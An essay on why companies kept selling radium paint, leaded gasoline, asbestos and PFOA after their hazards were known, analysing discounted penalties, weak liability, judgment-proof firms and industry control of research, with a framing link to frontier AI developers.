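# Why firms keep deploying a technology after its hazards are known: radium, leaded gasoline, asbestos and frontier AI

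## Three hazardous products and the time it took to limit them

Companies kept selling radium paint, leaded gasoline and asbestos for years or decades after doctors, inspectors or the companies' own staff had evidence that these products injured people. Each product did its job well, which is partly why it lasted. This history is relevant to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because its developers also sell something with widely discussed dangers, many of which they announce themselves.

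### What the products were

Paint containing radium, a radioactive metal, glowed in the dark because alpha particles from the decaying radium struck zinc sulfide in the paint and made it give off light. Coursey (2022), in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*, dates the commercial paint to 1913, when the physician Sabin von Sochocky produced it in New York. A year later he co-founded the company that became the U.S. Radium Corporation of Orange, New Jersey. A rival, the Standard Chemical Company of Pittsburgh, had a dial-painting subsidiary in Illinois. The US Army and Navy bought glowing instrument dials during the First World War, and a market in luminous watches followed. Radium cost $100,000 a gram, but the paint contained only about a milligram for every 30 or 40 grams of zinc sulfide. The painters were the people most exposed. Nearly all were young women, and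 some were only 15. The Orange plant employed as many as 250 at its peak. To paint small watch dials, the women drew the brush to a point between their lips and swallowed some of the paint.

Fuel in a high-compression engine tends to ignite too early, which causes the hammering called knock and limits the engine's power. Researchers at General Motors discovered on December 9, 1921 that tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, stopped the knock at a dose of two to four grams per gallon, according to *ETHYL*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005). They knew that other substances, including ethyl alcohol, also worked, but the lead compound cost only a penny per gallon of fuel treated and they expected to make more money from it. General Motors, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold it through a joint venture, the Ethyl Corporation. Lead also protected the exhaust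 valve seats of older engines from wear, as the US Environmental Protection Agency noted when it finished removing lead from gasoline (EPA, 1996). Workers who made the concentrated additive faced the heaviest exposure, followed by garage attendants and then practically everyone who lived near traffic, including children, who are the most sensitive to lead. According to Kovarik, leaded fuel made up 90 percent of US gasoline between 1930 and 1976.

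Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist heat and fire and can be spun and woven like cotton. The three main commercial types are chrysotile (white), crocidolite (blue) and amosite (brown). *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, begins the industry's history with the chrysotile mines at Thetford, Canada, in 1879. Within 20 years manufacturers had more than 100 asbestos products. The mineral insulated boilers and pipes, lined brakes and fireproofed buildings. One enthusiast claimed in 1919 that it could have prevented 95 percent of the 2,216 deaths in theater fires during the 1870s and 1880s. That figure is hard to believe, but asbestos did protect against fire. The large firms included Turner Brothers and Cape in Britain and Johns Manville in the United States. Miners and textile workers breathed the dust, as did tradesmen who fitted insulation, workers' families, neighbors of the factories,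 and people who used buildings with crumbling insulation.

### What it means to say that a hazard was "known"

A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk is how likely and how large the harm is at a given exposure. In 1924, after several of their workers had died, the makers of leaded gasoline relied on this difference when they argued that motorists were safe because gasoline diluted the additive. That claim about risk could be wrong even if everyone agreed about the hazard.

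"Known" covers at least three states of knowledge, and much of the argument over who should have acted, and when, comes from confusing them. A hazard is *suspected* when a competent observer has seen cases, or has good reason to expect them, but nobody has counted them. It is *measured* when somebody has put a number on the harm or the dose, such as the share of long-serving workers who have a disease or the micrograms of radium in a skeleton. It is *generally accepted* when most independent experts and the responsible authorities treat the link between the product and the harm as settled.

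These grades apply to a specific claim about harm to specific people, not to a substance as a whole. Doctors in 1922 generally accepted that lead poisoned the workers who handled it. The claim that lead from exhaust would poison the public was still a suspicion, and independent researchers did not measure the contamination properly until the 1960s. Asbestos passed through the grades three times, once for each of three diseases. Inspectors suspected asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 1898. A British government survey measured it in 1930, and regulation followed within a year. Reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers began in the 1930s, and a study measured the excess in 1955. For mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, Gee and Greenberg date the decisive study to 1960 and acceptance by most experts to 1964. So in 1950 one company director could truthfully have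 called the dangers of asbestos "known" while another called them "unproven", if the first meant asbestosis and the second meant lung cancer or mesothelioma.

Latency, the time between exposure and visible harm, slows the move from one grade to the next. For asbestos, it averages about 40 years for mesothelioma and 20 to 25 for lung cancer. Gee and Greenberg describe a British surgeon who, as a student and trainee between 1966 and 1973, used hospital tunnels with damaged asbestos pipe insulation. The surgeon died of mesothelioma at 47, and the family received £1.15 million in 2000. Nobody could have measured that harm in 1973 because it had not yet appeared.

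### The dates

| Product | First commercial use | First documented warning | First evidence inside a firm | First binding limit | End of main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radium paint | 1913 | 1924 (suspected) | June 1925 (measured) | Guidance only, May 1941 | No single year; tritium and promethium replaced radium |
| Leaded gasoline | February 1923 | October 1922 (suspected, for the public) | September 1923 (generally accepted, for workers) | November 1973, US | January 1996, US roads; July 2021, road fuel worldwide |
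| Asbestos | 1879 | 1898 (suspected) | 1924 (suspected) | 1931, UK | 1999, UK; 2005, deadline for EU states; US phase-out under way |

*First commercial use* is the year a firm first made or sold the product for customers. For asbestos, it is the year the Thetford mines opened, used as a proxy for the start of the industry.

*First documented warning* is the earliest recorded concern by a named person about the product or the trade that worked with it. It excludes general knowledge about the raw material, which for lead dates back to Roman times. The radium date is the year Theodor Blum, a New Jersey dentist, examined the ruined jaw of a former dial painter and suspected the paint. Physicists had known for years that radium could burn the skin, but the danger of swallowing it was a new idea. The leaded gasoline date is that of a letter the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public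 Health Service four months before the first sale. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, quote his prediction that lead oxide dust would linger at street level on busy roads. The asbestos warning came from Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, who reported injured lungs among the workers and described the "sharp glass-like jagged nature" of the dust under a microscope.

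*First evidence inside a firm* is the hardest column to fill, because there is seldom a record of when managers began to worry. The table uses the first death of a worker at the named company that a doctor or the company attributed to the product. At U.S. Radium, this was the death of the chemist Edwin Leman, whose autopsy in June 1925 found radium in several organs. The company had received a Harvard team's report on its plant in June 1924 and gave the state labor department an altered version. At General Motors and DuPont, deaths among workers on the lead additive began in September 1923. At Turner Brothers, the first was the death of Nellie Kershaw, which was the subject of an inquest in 1924. This rule tends to give dates that are too late. Several university scientists had written to General Motors about the additive in 1922, and Coursey shows that a physicist who joined the radium company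 in 1920 had already learned about the dangers of radium in a government laboratory.

*First binding limit* means the first national rule with legal force that caps, conditions or bans a use. Advice and voluntary promises do not qualify. This excludes the limit of 0.1 micrograms of radium in a person's body that the US National Bureau of Standards published in May 1941, because it was only federal guidance. Leaded gasoline met local sales bans as early as 1924. Kovarik lists New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey, while Needleman and Gee name New York State. The industry accepted a voluntary ceiling in 1926, after a federal conference and a short inquiry. The first national legal limit came on November 28, 1973, when EPA (1973) announced that refiners must cut the average lead content of their gasoline to 1.7 grams per gallon by July 1975 and 0.6 grams by July 1978. The British asbestos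 regulations of 1931 were the first in the world to control asbestos dust.

*End of main use* is the date the principal use was banned, if it was. Radium paint has no such date, because dial painting continued under tighter precautions until manufacturers had safer radioactive materials to replace it. By 1995, the year before the American ban, leaded fuel had shrunk to 0.6 percent of US gasoline sales. The worldwide date comes from UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), which records the last sales for cars, in Algeria. Small piston-engine aircraft in the United States still burn leaded fuel, which the federal aviation regulator aims to end by 2030 (FAA, 2026). A 2024 US rule bans the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos on phase-out schedules that run from months to years. In November 2026, Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, dismissed the challenges to the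 rule from both industry and health groups because none of them had shown a concrete injury that entitled it to sue.

Asbestos took 33 years to go from first warning to first binding limit, and leaded gasoline took 51. Radium took 17 years to reach a limit that was only advisory. People did not always become safer when the limits were introduced. Dial painters had largely stopped pointing brushes with their lips after 1926, long before the guidance of 1941. The 1931 asbestos rules, by contrast, covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the workers who cut and fitted the finished material, many of whom breathed more dust than the factory workers did.

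### Who pays for the harm

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who profit from it. Turner Brothers' annual profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, while sick workers, their families, the health service and insurers bore most of the cost of asbestos disease. Gee and Greenberg argue that this externality slowed the spread of substitutes by keeping the price of asbestos artificially low, and that cartels also slowed it.

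Lawsuits can move some of that cost back to the firm, and how much depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the injured person must prove that the firm was careless, for example that a factory owner knew dust was harmful and left the extractor fans off. Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. If a brake lining shatters because of a manufacturing flaw and injures a mechanic, the maker pays even if it took care in making the lining.

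Proof of what a company knew is usually in its own files. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant internal documents at a stage called discovery. For instance, Gee and Greenberg's bibliography lists a 1964 report by Turner Brothers' company doctor on a visit to the Canadian mines as a "discovered" document.

When a disease takes years to appear, the deadline for bringing a claim can pass before the worker knows of the illness. This deadline, called the limitation period, may run from the injury or, under later rules, from the injury's discovery. Grace Fryer, the painter whom Blum examined in 1924, had left the radium plant in 1920. A two-year deadline that ran from her last day at work would have expired in 1922, before a dentist had any reason to suspect the paint. As the lawyer Jon Gelman explains in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026), New Jersey now starts the limitation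 period for occupational disease claims when the worker knows of the disease and its connection with the job.

Many injured workers never reach a court. Workers' compensation is a no-fault scheme that pays fixed sums for listed work injuries and usually bars the worker from suing the employer. The worker gets a quicker and more certain payment but gives up the chance of a larger one. A British government inquiry into industrial diseases heard evidence about asbestos in 1906 but left it off the list, and special compensation arrangements for asbestosis began only with the reforms of 1931. The sums could also stay fixed for decades. Long after the 1930s, Turner Brothers' arrangements still included £1 a week for the widow of a worker with asbestosis, on terms that had barely changed since that decade.

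## When it pays a firm to continue despite known harm

A firm that knows it is causing harm can still make more money by continuing than by stopping if it has to pay for only part of that harm. Whether continuing is more profitable depends on the expected sanction, which is the penalty the firm foresees multiplied by the chance of having to pay it and discounted for delay.

### The deterrence inequality

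Suppose a firm cares only about its value to shareholders. It will pay for a precaution only if

C < p × (L + R) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here C is the cost of the precaution, and p is the chance that someone catches the firm and makes it pay. L is the legal penalty, R is the business the firm loses through a damaged reputation, r is the yearly interest rate and t is the number of years until the firm pays. Dividing by (1 + r)^t accounts for the lower cost of a bill due later. At 9.8% a year, a firm can cover a $100 bill due in ten years by setting aside about $39 today.

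The precaution is worth taking for society if C is less than the harm it prevents. That harm enters the firm's inequality only to the extent that courts, regulators and customers turn it into a penalty, and the penalty can fall short. Turner Brothers' £1 a week to widows was fairly certain but tiny. Another firm may face an enormous bill that is unlikely to arrive, or that will arrive after everyone involved has retired. C can also be larger than it looks if rivals who skip the precaution would take the firm's customers, a particular worry among competing AI developers.

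A firm is deterred by its managers' estimates of these quantities at the time, and outsiders can seldom see those estimates. The best worked example therefore comes from a company whose internal files came out in court.

### DuPont's choice in 1984

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs a decision at DuPont, one of the companies behind leaded gasoline, from thousands of documents that lawyers obtained in discovery. From 1951, DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which it called C-8, to make the nonstick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA steadies the reaction that produces Teflon. It does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood.

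By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist knew that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in the offspring of exposed rats. DuPont moved its female workers away from the chemical and monitored seven babies whose mothers had worked with it. Two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from towns near a DuPont plant, and the company's tests found PFOA in it.

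DuPont managers met at headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, that May. According to Shapira and Zingales, the managers had three options: stop using PFOA, keep using it but install equipment to cut the emissions, or keep using it without that equipment. DuPont chose the third and expanded production. According to EWG (2003), an environmental campaign group, the plant's releases rose from 37,000 pounds a year in 1984 to 86,806 pounds in 1999.

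Shapira and Zingales put a value on each option in 1984 dollars. The cheapest way to cut emissions was an incinerator, which DuPont's engineers expected to cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. At an interest rate of 5.6% after inflation, this comes to $18.8 million. (That is roughly the cost of running the incinerator forever. If it had run only until 2013, when DuPont gave up PFOA, the cost would have been about $15 million.)

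The estimate of harm covers six diseases that an independent scientific panel later linked to PFOA, among the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts. Each year of exposure added, for example, 21 cases of kidney cancer and about one of testicular cancer. Medical costs and lost lives, with each life valued at $3.6 million, come to $369 million. This total is a minimum because it leaves out environmental damage, the suffering of people who survived their illness, and harm to everyone who lived farther away.

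The profits at stake were much larger. Managers thought that doing without PFOA would jeopardize $100 million to $200 million in annual profits, which Shapira and Zingales convert into a present value of $760 million to $1.5 billion, or about $1.1 billion on average. The profit estimate is probably the weakest of the three figures. They cite the meeting memo for the annual profits, but the archived copy (Schmid 1984, *C-8 Meeting Summary*) contains costs per pound of product and no profit figure.

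On these numbers, stopping would have cost more than the counted harm, while the incinerator would have cost about a twentieth of it. The engineers had designed the incinerator for the exhaust of the plant's dryers. According to the charts attached to Schmid's memo, the plant released about 16,000 pounds of PFOA a year into the air and the same amount into water, so burning the exhaust would have left much of the pollution untouched. But the incinerator would have been worthwhile if it prevented a little over 5% of the health costs. In a working paper with the same title, Shapira and Zingales (2017) also report DuPont's later defense that incineration might have released a different toxic chemical, an argument that failed in court. Company records gave cost as a reason for rejecting the incinerator and included plans for a design that would have prevented such a release.

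### What the penalties were worth

In 2005, 21 years after the meeting, DuPont settled a class action over drinking water for $107 million, agreed to finance a health study and medical monitoring worth about $350 million, and paid the EPA $16.5 million for failing to report what it knew. The total was about $474 million. In 2017, 33 years after the meeting, about 3,550 people settled their injury claims for $670 million. DuPont (2017) announced that it would pay half and that Chemours, a company it had spun off, would pay the rest. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

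To find what these payments were worth to a manager in 1984, Shapira and Zingales discount them at 9.8%, the rate on short-term government debt at the time:

$474 million ÷ 1.098^21 ≈ $67 million

$670 million ÷ 1.098^33 ≈ $31 million

The sum is about $97 million. Dividing the incinerator's $18.8 million cost by this sum gives a break-even probability of 19%. A manager who foresaw every later payment, but thought the chance of having to make them was below 19%, would have increased the company's value by not building the incinerator. No probability would have justified giving up PFOA altogether, because even if the penalties were certain, $97 million is far less than $1.1 billion in profits.

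Most of the weakness of the penalties came from delay, as becomes clear if the same payments fall due on other dates.

| When DuPont pays | Value in 1984 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $474 million in 2005 and $670 million in 2017 (as happened) | $97 million | 19% |
| Both payments 10 years earlier | $248 million | 7.6% |
| Both payments 20 years earlier | $630 million | 3.0% |
| Both payments in 1989, five years after the decision | $717 million | 2.6% |

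If DuPont had expected to pay within five years, a 3% chance of getting caught would have been enough to make the incinerator the cheaper choice.

Shapira and Zingales sometimes summarize their result by saying that $1 billion paid in 2017 equals $100 million in 1984, which is wrong by their own method. A billion dollars paid in 2017 would have been worth about $46 million in 1984, and the break-even probability would have been 41%. The $100 million figure depends on much of the money being due 12 years before 2017. Their $746 million figure for payments made 20 years sooner is also higher than the dated payments imply, but neither error changes the conclusion.

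The 19% assumes that the incinerator would have spared DuPont all the penalties. If it had prevented only half of them, which seems plausible given how much PFOA went into the river, the break-even probability would have been 39%. A higher interest rate also raises the figure. Ten-year government bonds yielded 13.5% on the day of the meeting, and at that rate the present value of the penalties falls to about $43 million. The break-even probability is then 43% with the incinerator's cost held at $18.8 million, or about 27% if the higher rate also applies to its running costs.

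Reputational losses work in the other direction, but the calculation sets them at zero. If they had been as large as the legal penalties, the threshold would have fallen to about 10%. Payments since 2017 add little to the bill. According to *Commitments and Contingent Liabilities*, a note in DuPont's accounts, the company had paid about $700 million by the end of 2025 toward its share of old liabilities for PFOA and related chemicals at all sites. Discounted from 2025 to 1984, that sum adds only about $15 million.

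### The chance of getting caught

Nobody knows how likely DuPont's managers thought it was that the company would have to pay, or whether they estimated the probability at all. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been below 19%, because DuPont had to pay only after four unlikely events had occurred.

The case against DuPont benefited from luck. It began with the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Through a family connection they found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. Among tens of thousands of documents, he noticed a passing reference to PFOA, a chemical he didn't recognize. A large firm kept paying his salary while he fought DuPont for almost 20 years. He was also helped by the company's emails. A DuPont lawyer had been running workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA,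 but staff, including that lawyer, wrote frankly in emails they did not realize the company's servers were keeping. West Virginia's highest court had also just begun to let people exposed to a dangerous substance by a company claim the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. Most states did not allow this, and a case against 3M over PFOA stalled in Minnesota for that reason. Bilott's team then spent $70 million of settlement money on research, offering residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview. About 65,000 people took part, which gave the scientific panel the evidence to link PFOA to six diseases. A further settlement of $670 million followed.

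If four independent events each have a 50% chance, the probability that all four happen is about 6%. I would not put much weight on that figure, because almost any history looks improbable when told in enough detail.

A different lawyer, a leak or a curious scientist might also have exposed the company, so the relevant probability is that of exposure by any route. Better evidence of that probability comes from 1991, when the EPA let chemical companies report risks late for a reduced penalty. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Companies had evidently been withholding a great deal of information without getting caught, and a manager in 1984 could reasonably have expected not to be caught either.

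### Why regulation and reputation did not fill the gap

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated chemicals already on the market, including PFOA, as safe until someone showed otherwise. The EPA could not order tests or restrict such a chemical without evidence of a substantial risk, and that evidence was most likely to come from the manufacturer. This gave DuPont a reason to know and report as little as possible. It reported PFOA under several names, which made the filings hard to connect. DuPont had set its own guideline of one part per billion for public exposure. After tests near the plant found higher levels, a team that DuPont and the state regulator had jointly appointed settled on a guideline of 150 parts per billion.

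Shapira and Zingales also blame the movement of staff between DuPont and its regulators. The state official who signed an agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that the company hired to carry it out. DuPont may have been the only other employer worth considering for a chemist in that part of West Virginia, so a chemist working for a regulator had little to gain from antagonizing it.

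Fines were too small to offset this. In 1993, according to the Corporate Research Project's *DuPont*, the EPA proposed fining DuPont $158,375 for leaving test data out of a 1984 notice. Even the $16.5 million of 2005 was worth only about $2.3 million in 1984, roughly an eighth of the incinerator's cost.

Reputation can discipline a firm only if damaging information comes out, spreads, convinces people and gives them a reason to take their business elsewhere. DuPont was the dominant employer and advertiser around the plant. Local journalists avoided the story, and fellow churchgoers shunned the Tennants. National newspapers took an interest from about 2003, once the lawsuits had produced documents they could safely quote. *DuPont Shareholders Know More*, a critical account of the company's disclosures, found that its regular reports to investors also generally left out what it had learned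 about PFOA.

By 2003, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no press coverage linking the other ten to the pollution. Chad Holliday, the chief executive for most of the 2000s, wrote a well-received book on sustainable business and later chaired the boards of Bank of America and Shell. Managers make a company's decisions, and these managers had little to fear, even though a company's reputation can outlast its managers.

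### Did DuPont's managers really reason this way?

The calculation shows that polluting could have been profitable, but not that anyone at DuPont made this calculation. The decision has other possible explanations.

One explanation is that the managers sincerely believed PFOA was safe at the levels their neighbors were exposed to. Schmid recorded a consensus that it posed no health hazard "at low level chronic exposure". The charts described it as "moderately toxic" but listed it as causing neither cancer nor birth defects, and cited reassuring studies finished in 1982. Seven months before the meeting, Raines (1983) had told colleagues in *C-8 Environmental Status* that the company had the chemical under control at work and knew of no medical problems from exposure. Raines also expected a substitute to drastically cut discharges into the river. These papers were confidential, so their reassuring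 tone was not meant for the public.

Yet those at the same meeting agreed that the deciding issue was "one of corporate image, and corporate liability", and treated DuPont as already liable for the previous 32 years. The company had an exposure limit for its workers but none for the public. It also becomes harder over time to believe that executives sincerely thought PFOA was safe. DuPont learned in 1988 that it caused cancer in animals. When the company's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure in 1991, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued", though they would have had less reason to wait if they had been confident that the chemical was safe.

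Each department may also have held only part of the evidence. The history of PFOA in Schmid's charts mentions the rat study and the transfer of female workers, but not the two babies with birth defects. Shapira and Zingales found no sign that the directors took part in the decision, and Bilott, after questioning the chief executive under oath, thought that the worst of the information had not reached the company's leaders. This explains how decent people could have approved the policy, but it does not excuse the company, since somebody decided what to pass on and what to study.

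Motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports what one already wants, fits the record well. Schmid expected the legal and medical departments to call for an end to all emissions, remarking that they had "no incentive to take any other position", and predicted that the product group would answer that the business could not afford it. Schmid thus treated a medical warning as one more department's bargaining position. But cold calculation would have produced much the same documents, so it is hard to tell from them which was at work.

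Pay is another possible explanation. Most directors belonged to a bonus plan tied to company earnings, and executives held options on about 1.5 million shares. Shapira and Zingales take this as evidence that they wanted what shareholders wanted. In the 2017 working paper they reject bad governance as an explanation, because even a far-sighted manager acting for shareholders could have made the same choice. That is fair, but a manager interested only in next year's bonus would have made it too. The memo hints at a narrower problem, that the business unit's interests differed from the company's. Schmid wrote that none of the options looked attractive to the unit that made Teflon powder, although the costs were small for the corporation. The incinerator would have added about 15 cents per pound to the cost of the unit's product, while the whole company would face a lawsuit decades later.

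Teflon benefited its users, which helps to explain why DuPont kept making it. But those benefits cannot explain why the company went without the incinerator, because customers would have had the same pans either way.

Shapira and Zingales concede that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm anyone, and that managers were uncertain how large the effects were. They see a repeated choice to continue when in doubt and to leave the doubt unresolved. The decision to continue is partly an inference from what happened next, because Schmid's memo records no final choice. Schmid personally expected DuPont to eliminate the emissions eventually, in some way that would not hurt the business.

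The DuPont case is good evidence that firms can behave like this, but one case can't show how often they do. Shapira and Zingales picked DuPont because a rich company with a good name and a long horizon should have been among the least likely to pollute this way. DuPont's files are public only because the lawsuits succeeded. Companies that installed the incinerator, or that polluted without getting caught, leave no comparable record.

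### When the firm cannot pay

DuPont could pay its penalties, but many firms could not. A firm is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a firm has less incentive to be careful. A business with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because it cannot lose more than it has.

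Suppose a business with $30,000 in assets has a 10% chance of causing a $100,000 accident, and could reduce that chance to 4% by spending $2,000. The precaution lowers the expected harm from $10,000 to $4,000, so it is well worth taking. But under strict liability, the most the business can lose is its $30,000, so the precaution lowers its expected payment only from $3,000 to $1,200. The business will not spend $2,000 to save $1,800.

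A negligence rule does better here. If a court would regard the $2,000 precaution as reasonable care, a business that takes it owes nothing after an accident, so spending $2,000 saves it $3,000 in expected payments. But a business with only $15,000 in assets would save at most $1,500, so it would again do nothing. A negligence rule also leaves careful firms free to take up activities that may be too dangerous even when run well, because those firms do not pay for the accidents that remain. Shavell illustrates the larger problem of firms that cannot pay for the harm they might cause with an electric utility that has $100 million in assets and builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

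A firm with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the business with $30,000 insured itself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that it would otherwise leave to its victims. The law can make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can observe how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. If they cannot, the firm may become less careful than before, because its own assets are no longer at risk.

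Governments could also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can shut out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. A chemical plant might be capable of causing millions of dollars of damage, but an accident might be so unlikely that the expected loss is only $100,000. Its owner could be able and willing to pay that amount without having millions in assets. Shavell also considered making parent companies liable, regulating safety directly and threatening managers with prison, each of which can deter a firm that has no more money to lose.

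A long delay between exposure and illness strengthens the incentive to continue. A firm that is solvent when it exposes people to a hazard may have few assets by the time they fall ill, as the later bankruptcies of asbestos firms illustrate. The firm can bring this about deliberately by delaying claims while it pays large dividends.

### What Shapira and Zingales would change

The obvious response to weak deterrence is a bigger fine, and Shapira and Zingales do not think it would be enough. A larger penalty gives a company more reason to hide the evidence, and it cannot exceed what the company is able to pay. In a blog post about the working paper, Shapira and Zingales add that bankrupting the few companies that get caught could weaken political support for environmental protection. They prefer measures that bring information out sooner or make delay more expensive:

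- **Rewards for whistleblowers:** employees could sue a polluter on the government's behalf and keep a share of the penalty.
- **Stronger duties for directors:** shareholders could sue directors who fail to monitor a central risk, and courts could count missing records against them.
- **Court-ordered research:** a company that exposes people to a hazard would have to pay for medical monitoring or independent studies.
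- **Sanctions for destroying evidence:** courts would assume that the missing documents were unfavorable to the company.
- **Interest on damages:** courts would add compound interest for the time between the victim's claim arising and the judgment.
- **Proof of safety for persistent chemicals:** manufacturers would have to study a substance that does not break down before selling it.
- **A tax on secret settlements:** companies would pay extra to keep the facts of a case confidential.

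Compound interest on the penalty addresses the discounting problem most directly, because the penalty grows while the company stalls. It would have made delay less worthwhile for DuPont during the years it spent fighting claims in court. But a victim's claim usually arises only when the illness does, so interest doesn't cover the decades between exposure and illness. For slow diseases, measures that uncover a hazard early matter more, because they can lead to action before the harm is done.

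## How companies controlled the evidence of harm

A company is less likely to get caught if it controls the evidence of harm, and the makers of all three products did so. U.S. Radium altered an expert's findings, the lead industry paid for most of the research on its own product, and asbestos companies decided what the scientists they funded could publish.

### U.S. Radium and the Drinker report

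Four workers from the radium factory in Orange died between 1922 and 1924. The recorded causes were phosphorus poisoning, mouth ulcers and syphilis, but other workers suspected the paint. Arthur Roeder, the company's president, asked the Harvard physiologist Cecil Drinker to investigate. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013), Drinker and two colleagues, Katherine Drinker (his wife) and William Castle, inspected the factory and spoke to the painters' doctors.

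*Radium girls* (Kovarik and Neuzil, 1996) recounts that Drinker found abnormal blood in virtually every worker and advanced bone decay in several. Dust from unused chairs glowed in the dark, as did the painters' hair, skin and underclothes. In June 1924 Drinker sent the company a report recommending changes to protect the workers.

Roeder blamed a contagious infection the women had caught elsewhere. He told Drinker that an internal report refuted the findings but refused to show it to him, and he promised supporting facts that he never sent. He insisted that Drinker had agreed to keep the work confidential. When Drinker wanted to publish, Roeder threatened to sue, and Drinker reluctantly held back.

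Roeder told people that Drinker's report cleared the company. U.S. Radium gave the New Jersey Department of Labor a version of the report stating that "every girl is in perfect condition". The department did not have the original to compare it with, and Drinker did not know that the department had a copy.

The Consumers League, a group that campaigned for safer workplaces, helped uncover the discrepancy between the two versions. A city health official in Orange had asked the League to look into the deaths. Its New Jersey chairman, Katherine Wiley, contacted Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial disease who sat on the League's national board and worked at Harvard with the Drinkers. Hamilton learned through the League what the labor department had on file, and in April 1925 she wrote to Katherine Drinker, quoting the line about perfect condition and asking whether Roeder could really "issue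 a forged report in your name".

Cecil Drinker then sent the department the original and published the findings later that year, despite the threat of a lawsuit. The state's labor commissioner ordered the company to adopt all the safety recommendations, which led the factory to close. The altered report went uncorrected for less than a year, but it might have gone uncorrected for much longer if Hamilton had not known both the League and the Drinkers.

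U.S. Radium also tried to reassure the women directly. Frederick Flinn, an industrial toxicologist at Columbia University, asked to examine Grace Fryer, telling her that friends had referred him. He said afterwards that her health was as good as his, and a second man in the room emphatically agreed. Fryer learned only later that Flinn worked under contract to the company and had no license to practice medicine, and that the second man was one of its vice presidents.

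A sick worker who believes such an assurance has no reason to see another doctor or a lawyer before the limitation period runs out. Fryer's lawyer, Raymond Berry, later argued that the women had not sued in time because the company had misinformed them. By 1928, five of them were seriously ill and their case was before a court. Flinn called a press conference that year to say that they could survive and that he had found no radioactivity in his tests. Other scientists had detected it in dial painters' breath.

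Some people at U.S. Radium probably did not understand the danger. When Drinker warned the company's chemist, who had lesions on his hands, the chemist "scoffed at the possibility of future damage". Drinker thought this attitude was typical of those in charge. Yet one of the company's publications for doctors listed dozens of references on radium's injurious effects, some dating back to 1906. Ignorance may explain why the painters had no protection before June 1924, but it cannot explain why somebody later rewrote Drinker's findings.

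### Kehoe's laboratory and the burden of proof

General Motors had more control over the first major study of leaded exhaust. The US Bureau of Mines tested the exhaust on animals under a contract that, according to Kovarik, let the company control the results and when they were released. At the end of October 1924, days after workers at a Standard Oil refinery had begun dying, General Motors told the government it was time to issue the report. The Bureau called the danger of lead accumulating in the streets "seemingly remote".

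The experiment could produce that result without anyone falsifying data. In a February 1925 letter, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson explained that the chemical analyses could be accurate and the experiment still useless (Henderson 1925). In a garage, lead dust builds up for months, but the Bureau's staff had blown so much air through the test chamber that no dust could collect. Henderson proposed running exhaust through an empty chamber for several weeks, shutting it off, and then keeping the animals in the dust.

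General Motors had asked Henderson to study the additive, but he declined because he wanted more freedom and money than the company offered. Hamilton wrote to the Surgeon General that workers would always doubt a reassuring result that General Motors had paid for, especially as the company had started selling the fuel before the result was known. She asked for an investigation by a public body "beyond suspicion".

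In 1926, a federal committee found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline but urged the government to keep investigating. Independent research then stalled for about 40 years. In its place, the lead industry supplied the research of Robert Kehoe, a professor of physiology at the University of Cincinnati who was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation and director of the Kettering Laboratory. The laboratory was named after Charles Kettering, the General Motors research chief who had championed leaded gasoline.

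Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed some lead from food and water and that the body had ways of coping with it. He held that lead did no harm below a certain threshold and that the public was far below it. He estimated that people took in about a third of a milligram a day from food and drink, and as little as a twentieth of that from the air. To find the threshold, his laboratory had people eat or breathe measured doses of lead, sometimes for years. This work led to the limits of 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults and 60 for children, which doctors used to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

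The lead industry was the main funder of research on lead and health, and it relied on the scientists it funded to interpret that research for everyone else. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, an account of the first federal limits on leaded gasoline, attributes much of the industry's influence to this arrangement. An official of the Public Health Service remarked that it was "extremely unusual" for one small group to do all the research on a medical question. In 1935, Kehoe told lawyers contesting a claim of lead poisoning that they would struggle to find an expert outside his own group. He added that his connection with Ethyl need not worry them, because his colleagues generally regarded him as unbiased.

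At the federal conference of 1925, Kehoe proposed that companies keep selling leaded gasoline until somebody showed that it actually harmed the public, and then stop at once. This rule can work if people independent of the seller are looking for harm. But it removes a harmful product only if someone carries out a study that could detect the harm, the study detects it, and the result becomes public. Suppose the seller's control of research limits the chance of a suitable study to 20%. If such a study has a 50% chance of finding the harm, and the finding has a 50% chance of becoming public, the rule will remove a harmful product only 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the product's record will look as clean as a harmless product's.

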